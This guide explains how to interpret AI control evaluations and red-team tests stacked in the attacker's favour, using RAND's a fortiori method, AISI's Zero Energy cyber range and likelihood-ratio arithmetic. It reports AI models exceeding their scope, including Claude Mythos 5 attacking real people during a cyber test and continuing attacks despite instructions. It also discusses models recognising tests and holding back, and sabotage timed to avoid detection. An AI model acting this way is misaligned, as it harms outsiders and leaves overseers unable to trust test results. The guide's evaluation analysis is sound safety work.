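# How to read AI control and red-team tests that favour the attacker

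## What a stacked test is and why testers run one

Companies that build advanced AI models use safeguards such as software that monitors what a model does, limits on what it can access, and people who investigate suspicious activity. Developers and outside evaluators test these safeguards by staging attacks on them. In some of these tests, the attacking side starts with help that a real attacker or misbehaving model would probably lack. Journalists, officials and board members who hear how many attacks succeeded will find the number hard to interpret unless they know what help the attackers had and why the testers gave it.

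In an invented case, a company wants to let an AI model work unsupervised on its internal software, with a second program monitoring it for sabotage. The company first hires six specialists to play a model attempting sabotage, and gives them a document explaining how the monitor works. They succeed in 18 of 30 attempts. A member of a parliamentary committee concludes that the safeguard fails 60 per cent of the time, while a member of the company's board concludes that the result is worthless because no real model would have the document.

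Both go too far. Sixty per cent is the success rate of six people who were trying to win and had the document in front of them, not the rate at which the safeguard will fail in ordinary use, where most of the model's work may involve no attack. The board member has a fair point about the document but has not asked why the specialists got it. A real model might have worked out most of its contents after months in the job, in which case giving the specialists the document changes little.

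### The basic terms

The *red team* is the people or AI systems that play the attacker in a test, and the *blue team* is those that defend. In the invented case, the six specialists are the red team, and the watching program and whoever answers its alarms are the blue team. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the red team reached its goal under the stated conditions, here 18 out of 30.

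A *control evaluation* is a test of whether safeguards would prevent harm if an AI model were trying to cause it, with a red team standing in for that model. The testers assume the bad intent, so the result is not evidence that the model has any. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). A control evaluation mostly provides evidence about opportunity.

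A *stacked test* is one whose conditions deliberately favour the red team. Not every control evaluation is stacked, and people also stack tests in fields outside AI.

### Why testers favour the attacker

One reason testers stack a test is that the attacker they worry about may not exist yet. METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It also expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. A company that tests its safeguards only against its current model may therefore learn little about whether they will work against next year's. Testers don't have next year's model, so they take skilled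 people or a current model and add help until the combination seems at least as dangerous as what they expect. They partly have to guess how much help that takes.

Another difficulty with using the model itself as the attacker is that it may recognise the test and behave well until the test ends. It has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A red team instructed to win avoids this problem, though it may be less capable than the model it stands in for.

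A red team may also have less time than a real attacker. It usually has a budget and an end date, while a real attacker can pick the moment and spend months preparing. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the cybersecurity of American weapon systems. Testers had taken control of systems with relatively simple tools and had operated largely undetected. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an American engineering publication, GAO warned that the Department of Defense did not know the full scale of the weaknesses, partly because the tests were limited in scope and sophistication. The tests may therefore have understated the problem, even though the attackers kept succeeding.

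In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, Kahn and Mann (1957) advised military planners to prepare for an enemy who is bright, knowledgeable and malevolent. By "knowledgeable" they meant that planners should assume the enemy knows any weakness he could have found with reasonable effort, even one the planners have only just discovered themselves. By that rule, giving the six specialists the document is justified if a real model could have learned the same things with reasonable effort. If it could not, the testers need another reason for providing it.

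### The a fortiori argument

The other main reason for stacking a test is that a successful defence is then stronger evidence that the safeguard works. A safeguard that stops an attacker stronger than any it will face in use should also stop weaker ones. Logicians call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". RAND's analysts turned it into a working method in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were comparing weapons and defences that no one could try out in a real war, for an audience that often disagreed with them.

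Kahn and Mann show the method on the simplified problem of how to spend 60 million dollars on protecting airfields from bombing. The analysts favour putting all of it into shelters. Three rival camps prefer local defences, area defences, or an equal split between the two. Each camp believes that its own equipment is 10 per cent more effective than the analysts assume, and that shelters are 10 per cent less effective. The analysts "bend over backwards" to hurt their own system, in the memorandum's words, by adopting these figures instead of disputing them and running the comparison again.

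Shelters still beat local defences in attacks of every size. They do about as well as the equal split in small and medium attacks, and much better in a large one. Area defences do better than shelters in a small attack (about 70 per cent of the target survives, compared with 65 per cent) but worse in a large one (under a tenth, compared with about a fifth). Kahn and Mann accept that someone who is sure a large attack will never come can stick with area defences. They say the analyst then has to argue that nobody should rely on a large attack not happening.

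When the favoured option loses its lead under hostile assumptions, they recommend a break-even analysis. The analyst works out which assumptions would make two options perform equally well, and asks the audience whether those assumptions are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Similarly, when a safeguard fails a stacked test, readers can ask how much help the red team needed before it started winning, and whether a real attacker is likely to have that much.

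Analysts can tilt a comparison through the choice of criterion as well as through the numbers. Quade (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, imagines a proposal to replace an existing missile with one that is more accurate but carries a lighter payload. Judging the two by how well they spare civilians favours the new missile, because accuracy counts heavily. Quade suggests judging them instead by deterrence, measured roughly by total deaths inflicted, because accuracy matters less there. If the new missile still comes out ahead, the case for it is stronger. AI testers can similarly tilt a test through the scoring, for instance by counting a partial breach as a full win for the red team.

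The argument depends on every disputed assumption leaning against the favoured option, as in the airfield example. AI tests do not always meet that condition, because a red team can have more of one advantage than a real attacker and less of another. Suppose the six specialists had the document but only two days, while a real model would have a year. They would know more than the real attacker but have far less time, and it is not obvious which matters more. If a safeguard held against them, that would not show that it could withstand an attacker stronger than the real one.

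Stacking is also useful only up to a point. Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, complains about studies that hold the enemy's forces fixed, where the planner assumes a maximum altitude for enemy fighters and then designs a bomber that flies slightly higher. But he also sees no use in assuming an enemy with unlimited resources, since that enemy always wins and there is nothing left to analyse. He advises letting the enemy do his worst within realistic limits. There is always a level of enemy capability at which one's own strategy fails, and he advises looking for it too. For an AI safeguard, this suggests running the test several times, giving the red team more help each time, and reporting where the defence failed, which is much more informative than one run with an all-powerful red team.

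Wohlstetter adds that "strong systems permit a fortiori arguments", but a safeguard that is only just good enough for the attackers it will really face may well fail a stacked test. Hitch (1960), in *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, recommends the a fortiori argument, which he describes as showing that a system does as well or better even in the least favourable circumstances. He also warns, however, that planning only to limit the worst outcome can be far too conservative. An AI company that tightened its safeguards until no red team could win under any conditions might leave its model unable to do much useful work.

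The argument works in only one direction. If a defence held against a stronger attacker, it should hold against a weaker one. But when the red team wins with a large advantage, it takes some calculation to work out what that implies about an attacker without it.

### Three kinds of advantage

Red teams get advantages for different reasons, and the reason affects what the result means.

A *compensating advantage* makes up for something a real attacker would have but the red team lacks, such as months of time. Suppose a homeowner hires a locksmith to test how easily a burglar could get in. The locksmith has one afternoon, while a burglar could watch the street for weeks, so the homeowner tells the locksmith when the family is usually out. This brings the test closer to a real burglary, even though a burglar would have to learn the family's schedule without the owner's help.

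A *safety margin* is an advantage that testers give the attacker beyond what they expect a real attacker to have. If the defence still succeeds, that is stronger evidence that it would work against a real attacker. Similarly, an inspector might load a lift built for eight people with the weight of ten. Nobody expects ten people to squeeze in, but if the lift runs smoothly with that load, eight people can ride in it with more confidence.

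An *accidental advantage* comes from an error in the test's setup. For example, a teacher might forget to wipe last year's answers off the whiteboard. The marks are then hard to interpret because the teacher didn't choose how much help to give and may not know which pupils read the answers.

The document in the invented case could be any of these. It compensates if a real model would have learned its contents on the job. It is a safety margin if a real model would never have come close to that knowledge and the testers handed it over to make the test harder. It is an accident if someone left it in a shared folder by mistake. The 18 wins should be read differently in each case, so readers need to know why the testers gave the help as well as what it was. Testers may also have mixed reasons. If they hand over more than is needed to make up for lost time, the excess is a safety margin. Help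 can also arrive halfway through a test. Penetration testers, who attack computer systems at the owner's request, use the term *leg-up* for access that a red team did not win itself but is given so that it can continue.

### When "unrealistic" is a fair objection

People who dislike a result often call the test unrealistic. GAO found that officials in charge of the weapon programmes it reviewed believed their systems were secure and discounted some test results as unrealistic. Some of those objections may have been sound, but the testers succeeded partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications, which were faults in the systems rather than advantages given to the testers.

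The objection is weakest against a compensating advantage. The locksmith's note is artificial, but it contains roughly what a patient burglar would know. Without it, the test would look more natural, but the attacker would be less realistic. A critic can still argue that the testers overcompensated, but that complaint is more specific, and the testers can answer it.

When testers add a safety margin, they deliberately make the attacker stronger than they expect a real one to be. Critics who call such a test unrealistic are right, but a defence that holds against a stronger attacker is more reassuring for that reason. Their objection matters if the defence failed, because the failure may have depended on the extra help.

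The label fits an accidental advantage best, since nobody chose that advantage to match an attacker. A reader should still ask whether the same mistake could happen outside the test. If the person who left a password in the test environment also sets up the company's real systems, the mistake may be worth reporting.

Tests can also be unrealistic in the defender's favour, as GAO's warning about their limited scope and sophistication shows.

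### Two neighbouring kinds of test

An ordinary capability test measures what a model can do, such as solving a set of problems or completing a piece of software, with no one trying to stop it. A higher score usually indicates a more capable model, which in METR's terms is evidence about means. The attack success rate in a control evaluation depends on both the red team and the safeguard. It can rise because the safeguard got worse, or because the testers found a better red team or gave it more help, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

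In a realistic exercise, the organisers try to reproduce the conditions both sides would face in a real attack. The attackers have only what real attackers would have, and the defenders might be working an ordinary shift without warning. The result is closer to a forecast than a stacked test's result is, but a few attempts are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed. The organisers also cannot faithfully reproduce the conditions of an attacker that does not exist yet.

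For its 2026 assessment, METR combined its own evaluations of AI models with information from the four companies and findings from a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic.

### The order of the reader's task

The two readers in the invented case went straight from 18 wins out of 30 to a verdict. It is safer to list first what the red team had, what the blue team had, and why the testers gave each advantage. A reader needs that list to weigh the result, which means comparing how surprising 18 wins would be if the safeguard were sound with how surprising they would be if it were weak. Estimating the risk comes next, and it needs facts the test did not measure, such as how often a model would attempt sabotage and how much damage a successful attempt would do. The last step is to check how the result is reported, because a headline writer can turn a carefully designed test into "AI safeguard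 fails 60 per cent of the time" by leaving out one sentence about the document.

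## Listing what the attacker and the defender were given

The first step in reading a test is to list what the attacker had in one column and what the defender had in another. Each row is a condition that could have changed the result. A reader can usually fill in most rows from the testers' report and should leave the rest blank.

The list starts with the real attacker, because what the test attacker was given is an advantage only relative to what the real attacker would have. In the invented case of the six specialists, the document about the monitor is a small advantage if the company is worried about a model that has worked on its software for months, but a large one if it is worried about an outsider who broke in yesterday.

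### What goes in the rows

Knowledge means what each side knew about the other before the test began. For the specialists, that is the document. For the defenders, it might be a warning that someone would stage an attack that week. Access means where the attacker started and what it could reach, such as accounts, machines or the internet. Knowledge does not guarantee access, though the two are easy to confuse. An attacker may know where a file is stored but be unable to open it.

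Time and budget can share a row, since running an AI model for longer costs more. The number of attempts needs its own row. Thirty attempts by people who learn from each failure are different from thirty independent attempts, and the consequences of a failure also matter. If the specialists could set off an alarm and try again the next day, they had a second chance that a real model caught in sabotage would probably not get.

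Skill covers who played the attacker. For an AI red team, that means the exact model, whether its safeguards were on, and its *scaffolding* (the software that lets the model use tools and keep working through a long task).

The list should have separate entries for the defender's tools and staff, because testers may reproduce the tools but leave out the people. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) discusses how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, moved away from ready-made hacking puzzles. One fault it lists is that the puzzles represent defensive monitoring poorly. A lack of monitoring gives the attacker an advantage, but it is easy to leave off the list because nobody had to provide it.

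The last two rows are the goal and the judge. The goal row should be detailed enough to show what the attacker did not have to do. For example, a red team might win by reaching a file, without having to take it unnoticed. The judge row records who decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and whether they had a stake in the result.

The reader then marks whether each entry helped or hindered the attacker, compared with the real attacker described at the top of the page. Based on the testers' reasons, the reader also marks each entry that helped as "compensating", "safety margin" or "accidental", or as "unknown" if the reason can't be found.

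### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. AISI built it with input from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to resemble the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In an earlier AISI range, the testers had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

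Three OpenAI models attacked it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news explainer, gives the median cost of a success as about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of that model's median. Headlines such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) used the time from this best run.

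The inventory below compares the models with a criminal group that has a similarly capable model and wants to get into a mid-sized company.

| Row | What the attacker had | What the defender had | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A broad goal and no planted route to look for | Threat modelling and an expert review of the design | Roughly neutral |
| Access | More internal access at the start than AISI intended, but no login credentials; no internet | A closed network | Extra access helped (accidental); no internet hindered |
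| Time and budget | Median cost of $168 or $429 per success | Five months to design, build and secure the range | Hindered, if the group could spend more |
| Attempts | 12 runs for each Astra model, one of them cut short | Nobody to learn from an earlier attempt | Helped (reason unknown) |
| Skill | Safeguards off; no human help | – | Safeguards off compensated; no human help hindered |
| Tools and staff | – | Automated controls, but nobody watching or responding | Helped (closest to a safety margin) |
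| Goal | Compromise the network | – | Helped, since the models did not have to stay hidden |
| Judge | AISI | AISI | No obvious lean |

Several of these marks are debatable, and someone with a different attacker in mind would change some of them.

The row for attempts contains a small choice that a reader might miss. GPT-6 Astra started 12 runs, and an infrastructure fault ended one of them early. Thesis9 describes the fault as unrelated, so leaving the run out seems fair. Even if a critic counted it as a failure, the model would have 11 successes in 12, or 92 per cent, and few conclusions would change. In a test with more abandoned runs, the choice could matter a lot. (Twelve out of 12 is also compatible with a true rate somewhat below 100 per cent.)

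### What helped the models

AISI ran the test without the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI warns in the summary of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. Its *Incident Report*, on an earlier cyber test, explains that AISI tests under "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

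Whether testing with the safeguards off is a compensating advantage or a safety margin depends on the attacker. An ordinary OpenAI customer has to deal with the safeguards, so for that attacker switching them off is a very generous margin. According to Thesis9, OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it still monitors. Someone running an openly downloadable model of equal ability would face much weaker obstacles, so for that attacker a test with safeguards off would be more realistic than one with them on. This case matters even if no such model existed in December 2026. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports the NCSC's view that open models usually trail the best ones by four to six months. The NCSC expects open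 models to have similar hacking abilities in 2027, when users might bypass or remove their safeguards.

The absence of security staff is harder to classify. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody was monitoring the network and responding to what the models did. AISI had said that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts, and that real, well-defended networks have them, so the gap was no accident. But it doesn't compensate for anything, and AISI may have found live defenders hard to provide in every run. The table lists it as closest to a safety margin because the models had an easier time than they would against an alert defender. It might give them no advantage, however, compared with attacking a real company where nobody looks at the alarms at night.

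The absence of staff also limits what the 12 successes can show. Thesis9 notes that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. None of these was part of the goal the models were given.

The clearest accidental advantage came from a misconfiguration that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the company. Security testers call this starting point "assumed compromise" and sometimes choose it on purpose.

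That makes the accident less damaging than it sounds. AISI wanted to learn whether a model could break in from outside and then work through the network, and it learned mostly about the second part. A board member can still use the result to judge what might happen after an employee's laptop falls into the wrong hands, but should be much more careful about using it to judge how well the company's outer defences would hold. The extra access doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded. But these runs don't show how often the Astra models would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should help answer that.

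### What held the models back

The models had no internet access, while a real attacker could look things up and fetch tools. AISI has not always restricted access in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber testing. In nine of the 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives such access as standard. The restriction protects outsiders but also handicaps the attacker, so a reader comparing AISI's cyber results from July and December has to allow for the change in access.

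The models also worked without human help, whereas a criminal group could have someone suggest another approach when the model got stuck. Some assessments, though, require the model to work alone. A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". If a tester gave advice, the result would be useless for judging whether the model had done this. AISI considers that the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. The wording of the threshold doesn't settle whether a network with nobody watching it is hardened enough to count.

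Budget and scaffolding are the other possible handicaps. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) or different prompting. This matters much more for Sol's failures than for the Astra models' successes, because the Astra models succeeded within the limits they had.

The size of the network could have helped or hindered the attacker. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The inventory should therefore mark the effect of network size as "unclear".

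### Why "stacked" is a claim to check

Zero Energy favoured the attacker in its starting position and defenders, but allowed fairly little internet access and human help. Someone could therefore use half of the list to argue that the test was stacked, or the other half to argue that it was a harsh test of the models.

Counting the marks doesn't settle whether the test was stacked, because three small handicaps may matter less than one large advantage, and nobody knows how many hours of human advice would be worth as much as a foothold inside the network. Listing the conditions is usually more useful than calling the test "stacked", because it lets other people disagree about particular items. In this test, the models started with extra internal access and faced no live defenders, but they had no internet access and no human help.

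A tester can find out how much a row matters by changing it and leaving the others alone, as AISI intends to do with the starting points. Comparing different tests is a poor substitute because many rows change at once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on another evaluator's test of the same model, using security challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. A newspaper could truthfully report that the model beats a hardened network every time, or that it fails most hard challenges. The two results don't conflict, because the tests had different targets, starting positions and definitions of success.

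They do agree about the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent of Irregular's three lower categories, well below GPT-6 Astra in each. A comparison between two models tested under the same conditions can be sound even if those conditions were odd. Assuming that either model would have the same success rate against a real company is riskier.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". The Astra models got through this particular network, and they may be able to do more, partly because both succeeded in every completed run. Finding their limit would take a harder test. Zero Energy could still show that GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, but it could not show a higher success rate.

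The handicaps may also have hidden some of the models' ability, since a model that wins without the internet or human help might manage harder targets with them. AISI reports that the models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing their own ideas, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It believes the models can probably do more than the results show.

The phrase refers to a floor on the models' ability under the test's conditions, which included extra access and no defending staff. It doesn't mean the models would succeed at least as often against a real company. The rate could well be lower if defenders responded and the models had no initial foothold. A reader can accept both that GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more capable than the test could measure and that 12 out of 12 is too high a success rate to expect on many real networks.

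### Handicaps that are easy to miss

People tend to notice advantages because somebody had to provide them, but handicaps often come from the ordinary limits of testing, and the testers may not think of them as conditions of the test.

The most common limit is a short engagement. Human testers may have a set number of days, and a model may be limited by how much text it can keep working with. In AISI's simulated tests of whether models would attack people outside their assigned task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried an attack through to the last stage in 8 per cent of runs. It also often ran into length limits, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, warn that its rate could have been higher in longer tests. A reader who saw only the 8 per cent might attribute it entirely to the model's restraint, although the length limits may also have kept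 it low.

Another hidden handicap is a red team that is less able than the system it stands in for. Suppose a company had owned the Zero Energy network in the summer of 2026 and had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. It might have seen no successful attacks and concluded that the network was secure. By December, AISI had published results for two newer models that got through in every completed run. The network would have been no worse, and the July result would still have been correct for GPT-5.6 Sol.

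Human red teams can have the same problem, though it is harder to notice. A control evaluation may use people who are very good at breaking into networks but have never tried to hide sabotage in ordinary software work, as a misbehaving model might. "Experienced security professionals" is too vague an entry for the skill row if the attack requires different experience.

### When the attacker recognises the test

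An AI attacker may also work out that it is in a test and behave differently. How much this matters depends on its instructions. The models in Zero Energy were told to attack, so recognising a simulation gave them no obvious reason to stop. The Astra models succeeded, so any holding back did not prevent them from completing a run. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model could in principle lose on purpose. The problem is greatest when testers give a model some other task and watch whether it misbehaves.

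AISI met this problem while investigating its own July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm. To understand it, the researchers replayed the situation by taking a summary of the model's work from shortly before the attack, changing some of the information in it, and letting the model continue in a simulation cut off from the internet.

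Some of the changes indicated, or stated outright, that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. When the researchers made about four changes and asked Mythos 5 separately about the attack, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 changes, it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

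Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the replays on six other models. Five of them often attacked, although they said when asked that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its written reasoning also showed more signs of suspecting that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they could not trust the results.

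A larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, modelled on the same kind of incident, gives some idea of how common such suspicions are. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of runs, but considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent. Newer Anthropic models attempted the final stage in 1 per cent of runs or fewer and showed much more awareness that they might be in a test. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the others.

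These two kinds of suspicion can bias a result in opposite directions. A model may attack more freely than it would in real use if it thinks its target is fake, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may hold back, and the test then understates the danger. The objection that the model knew it was a test is therefore incomplete without an account of what the model thought the test was for.

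GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never attempted the final stage in the scenarios, but for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attempt the final stage in an easier environment. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside its task, but it is unclear whether it would behave as well if it did not suspect a test. Their 0 per cent results would therefore need a note in the access row for GPT-5.5 and in the knowledge row for Opus 5.5.

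Testers judge whether a model recognised a test by reading its reasoning or asking it afterwards, and the two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 hardly ever raised the possibility of an alignment test while working, but it identified the purpose in 45 per cent of cases when the researchers asked. Both kinds of evidence come from the model itself, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify them. Testers who report that a model "showed no awareness of being tested" should therefore explain how they checked.

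AISI has raised a related worry that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding. Even without recognising the test, such a model would hold back if it judged its chances to be poor, as they often are in a short test with alert observers.

Testers should not dismiss bad behaviour in simulations. In the July incident, Mythos 5's output described its targets as simulated, but they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more caution when the model suspects it is in a simulation.

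### When a row is blank

Test reports rarely cover every row. A blank does not mean that conditions were normal, and it does not mean that the testers are hiding something. A practical approach is to fill the blank first with the answer most favourable to the attacker and then with the least favourable. If the conclusion stays the same, the reader can move on. If it changes, it is worth writing to the testers, and these are the questions to ask:

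- Which real attacker did the red team stand in for, and what did the testers expect that attacker to have?
- What did the attacker know about the defences, and did the defenders know that a test was under way?
- Where did the attacker start, and was that where the testers had planned for it to start?
- What limit on time, money or computing did the attacker have, and how many failed attempts ended because they hit it?
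- How many attempts did the testers begin, how many did they count, and who decided to leave out the rest? Could the attacker learn from one attempt to the next?
- Why did the testers choose this red team, and has it succeeded at a comparable task before? If it was an AI model, which version was it, and were its safeguards on?
- Did the red team include people who could help the model when it got stuck?
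- Which of the defender's usual tools were running, and was anyone free to respond to an alarm?
- What exactly counted as a success, and what would a real attacker still have had to do afterwards?
- Who judged the attempts, and would that person or their employer have preferred a particular answer?
- If the attacker was an AI model, how did the testers check whether it recognised the test, and what did it seem to think the test was for?
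- For each advantage, did the testers give it to make up for something the attacker lacked, to make the test harder for the defence, or by mistake?

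## What a win or a loss for the attacker shows

A homeowner learns little when a master locksmith opens the front door, because a master locksmith can open most locks, good or bad. If a ten-year-old opens it with a hairpin, the lock is bad. If the locksmith can't open it, the lock is probably excellent, but a lock that only keeps out the child may be quite ordinary.

When a test favours the attacker, the attacker is likely to win even against good safeguards, so a win is only mildly bad news for the safeguards, while a loss is very good news. In a realistic test, a win is usually more informative than a loss.

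### The likelihood ratio

The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the safeguards are adequate and that they are inadequate. Someone has to define "adequate" before the test. Here it means that the safeguards would stop nearly every attempt by the real attacker the company is worried about. This is a simplification, since safeguards vary in how well they work, but two hypotheses suit a yes-or-no decision.

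A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a result is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose a red team would win 95 per cent of the time against inadequate safeguards and 60 per cent against adequate ones. The likelihood ratio for a win is then 95/60, so a win is about 1.6 times as probable if the safeguards are inadequate.

A reader applies Bayes' rule by multiplying their odds of inadequacy before the test by the ratio, which gives their odds after it. Even odds mean a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way.

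### Four possible results

Suppose 200 companies each run the stacked test once, 100 with adequate safeguards and 100 with inadequate ones. The red team wins against 95 of the inadequate safeguards and 60 of the adequate ones. Inadequate safeguards therefore account for 95 of the 155 wins (61 per cent) but only 5 of the 45 losses (11 per cent).

Now suppose the same companies run a realistic test, in which the attacker wins 40 per cent of the time against inadequate safeguards and 5 per cent of the time against adequate ones. Of the 45 wins, 40 (89 per cent) are against inadequate safeguards. Of the 155 losses, 60 (39 per cent) are against inadequate safeguards.

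| Result | Probability if inadequate | Probability if adequate | Effect on the odds of inadequacy | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked test, attacker wins | 0.95 | 0.60 | Multiplied by 1.6 | 61% | 15% |
| Stacked test, attacker loses | 0.05 | 0.40 | Divided by 8 | 11% | 1% |
| Realistic test, attacker wins | 0.40 | 0.05 | Multiplied by 8 | 89% | 47% |
| Realistic test, attacker loses | 0.60 | 0.95 | Divided by 1.6 | 39% | 7% |

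The last column is for a reader who thought before the test that the safeguards were probably adequate. That reader should still think so if the attacker wins the stacked test, but should put the probability that the safeguards are inadequate close to half if the attacker wins the realistic test.

The 61 per cent is the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, given one win and even starting odds. None of these percentages is an attack success rate. A reader who started with different odds would use the same ratio but get a different probability.

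### When the attacker always wins

Testers can give a red team so much help that it beats every safeguard. The probability of a win is then 1 whether the safeguard is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio for a win is 1 and a win is no evidence either way. A loss would be informative, but it never happens. Wohlstetter made the same complaint about the enemy with unlimited resources.

Tests can come close to this extreme. If the red team wins 99 per cent of the time against inadequate safeguards and 90 per cent of the time against adequate ones, a win multiplies the odds of inadequacy by only 1.1. A loss divides them by 10, slightly more than in the example above, but even a company with adequate safeguards has only a one-in-ten chance of getting that result. Testers who keep adding help for the red team therefore make a loss slightly stronger evidence of adequacy, but much less likely to happen.

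At the opposite extreme, an attacker too weak to beat any safeguard is just as useless, because the company learns nothing when its safeguards hold.

### Evidence comes from the gap

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI testing in general. Kaur mainly discusses tests in which someone tries to make a model produce harmful output, but the argument covers any procedure that may or may not succeed. The value of a result as evidence depends on how often the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system compared with an acceptable one, so a high attack success rate alone is not evidence that a system is unsafe.

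Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If a red-team campaign has a 0.90 probability of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 0.10 probability against an acceptable one, a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety, which divides the odds of danger by 9. If the probability against an acceptable model is 0.85 instead, five independent failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits, less than the single failure in the first case. If both probabilities are 0.90, failed campaigns provide no evidence, however many there are.

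Both kinds of campaign succeed 90 per cent of the time against unsafe models, so you cannot tell them apart from that figure alone. (Kaur's numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real test.) If a campaign also succeeds 85 per cent of the time against safe models, a win is even weaker evidence than a loss. Five wins in a row would multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by about 1.3.

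"Gap" here means a ratio rather than a difference. For a win, it is one probability of winning divided by the other, and for a loss, one probability of losing divided by the other. In both tests in the worked example, the probabilities of winning differ by 35 percentage points, but the ratio for a win is 1.6 in one test and 8 in the other, so a win is stronger evidence in the second.

Kaur also defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds when the testing budget is fixed. Each direction has its own ceiling. In the stacked test above, it is 8 towards adequacy but only 1.6 towards inadequacy. Rescoring or regrouping the results cannot raise the ceiling, so a company that wants stronger evidence has to run a better test or more tests.

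By the same arithmetic, a test in which an attack succeeds can still be evidence that the model is safer. Kaur considers using 520 fixed prompts to tell whether a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, we would expect about five harmful answers, so finding exactly one gives 2.77 bits of evidence for the lower rate. Finding none gives 3.78 bits.

### A campaign is one trial

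The fixed prompts in that example can count as 520 trials if they are reasonably independent. An adaptive campaign, in which the attackers use what they learned from each attempt to choose the next, counts as one trial because the attempts share the attackers' ideas and blind spots. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a hundred probes, each depending on the last. If the expert misunderstands the defence at the start, all hundred may fail for the same reason.

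A second trial starts over with a different operator, or a different random seed if the attacker is an AI model, and carries nothing over from the first.

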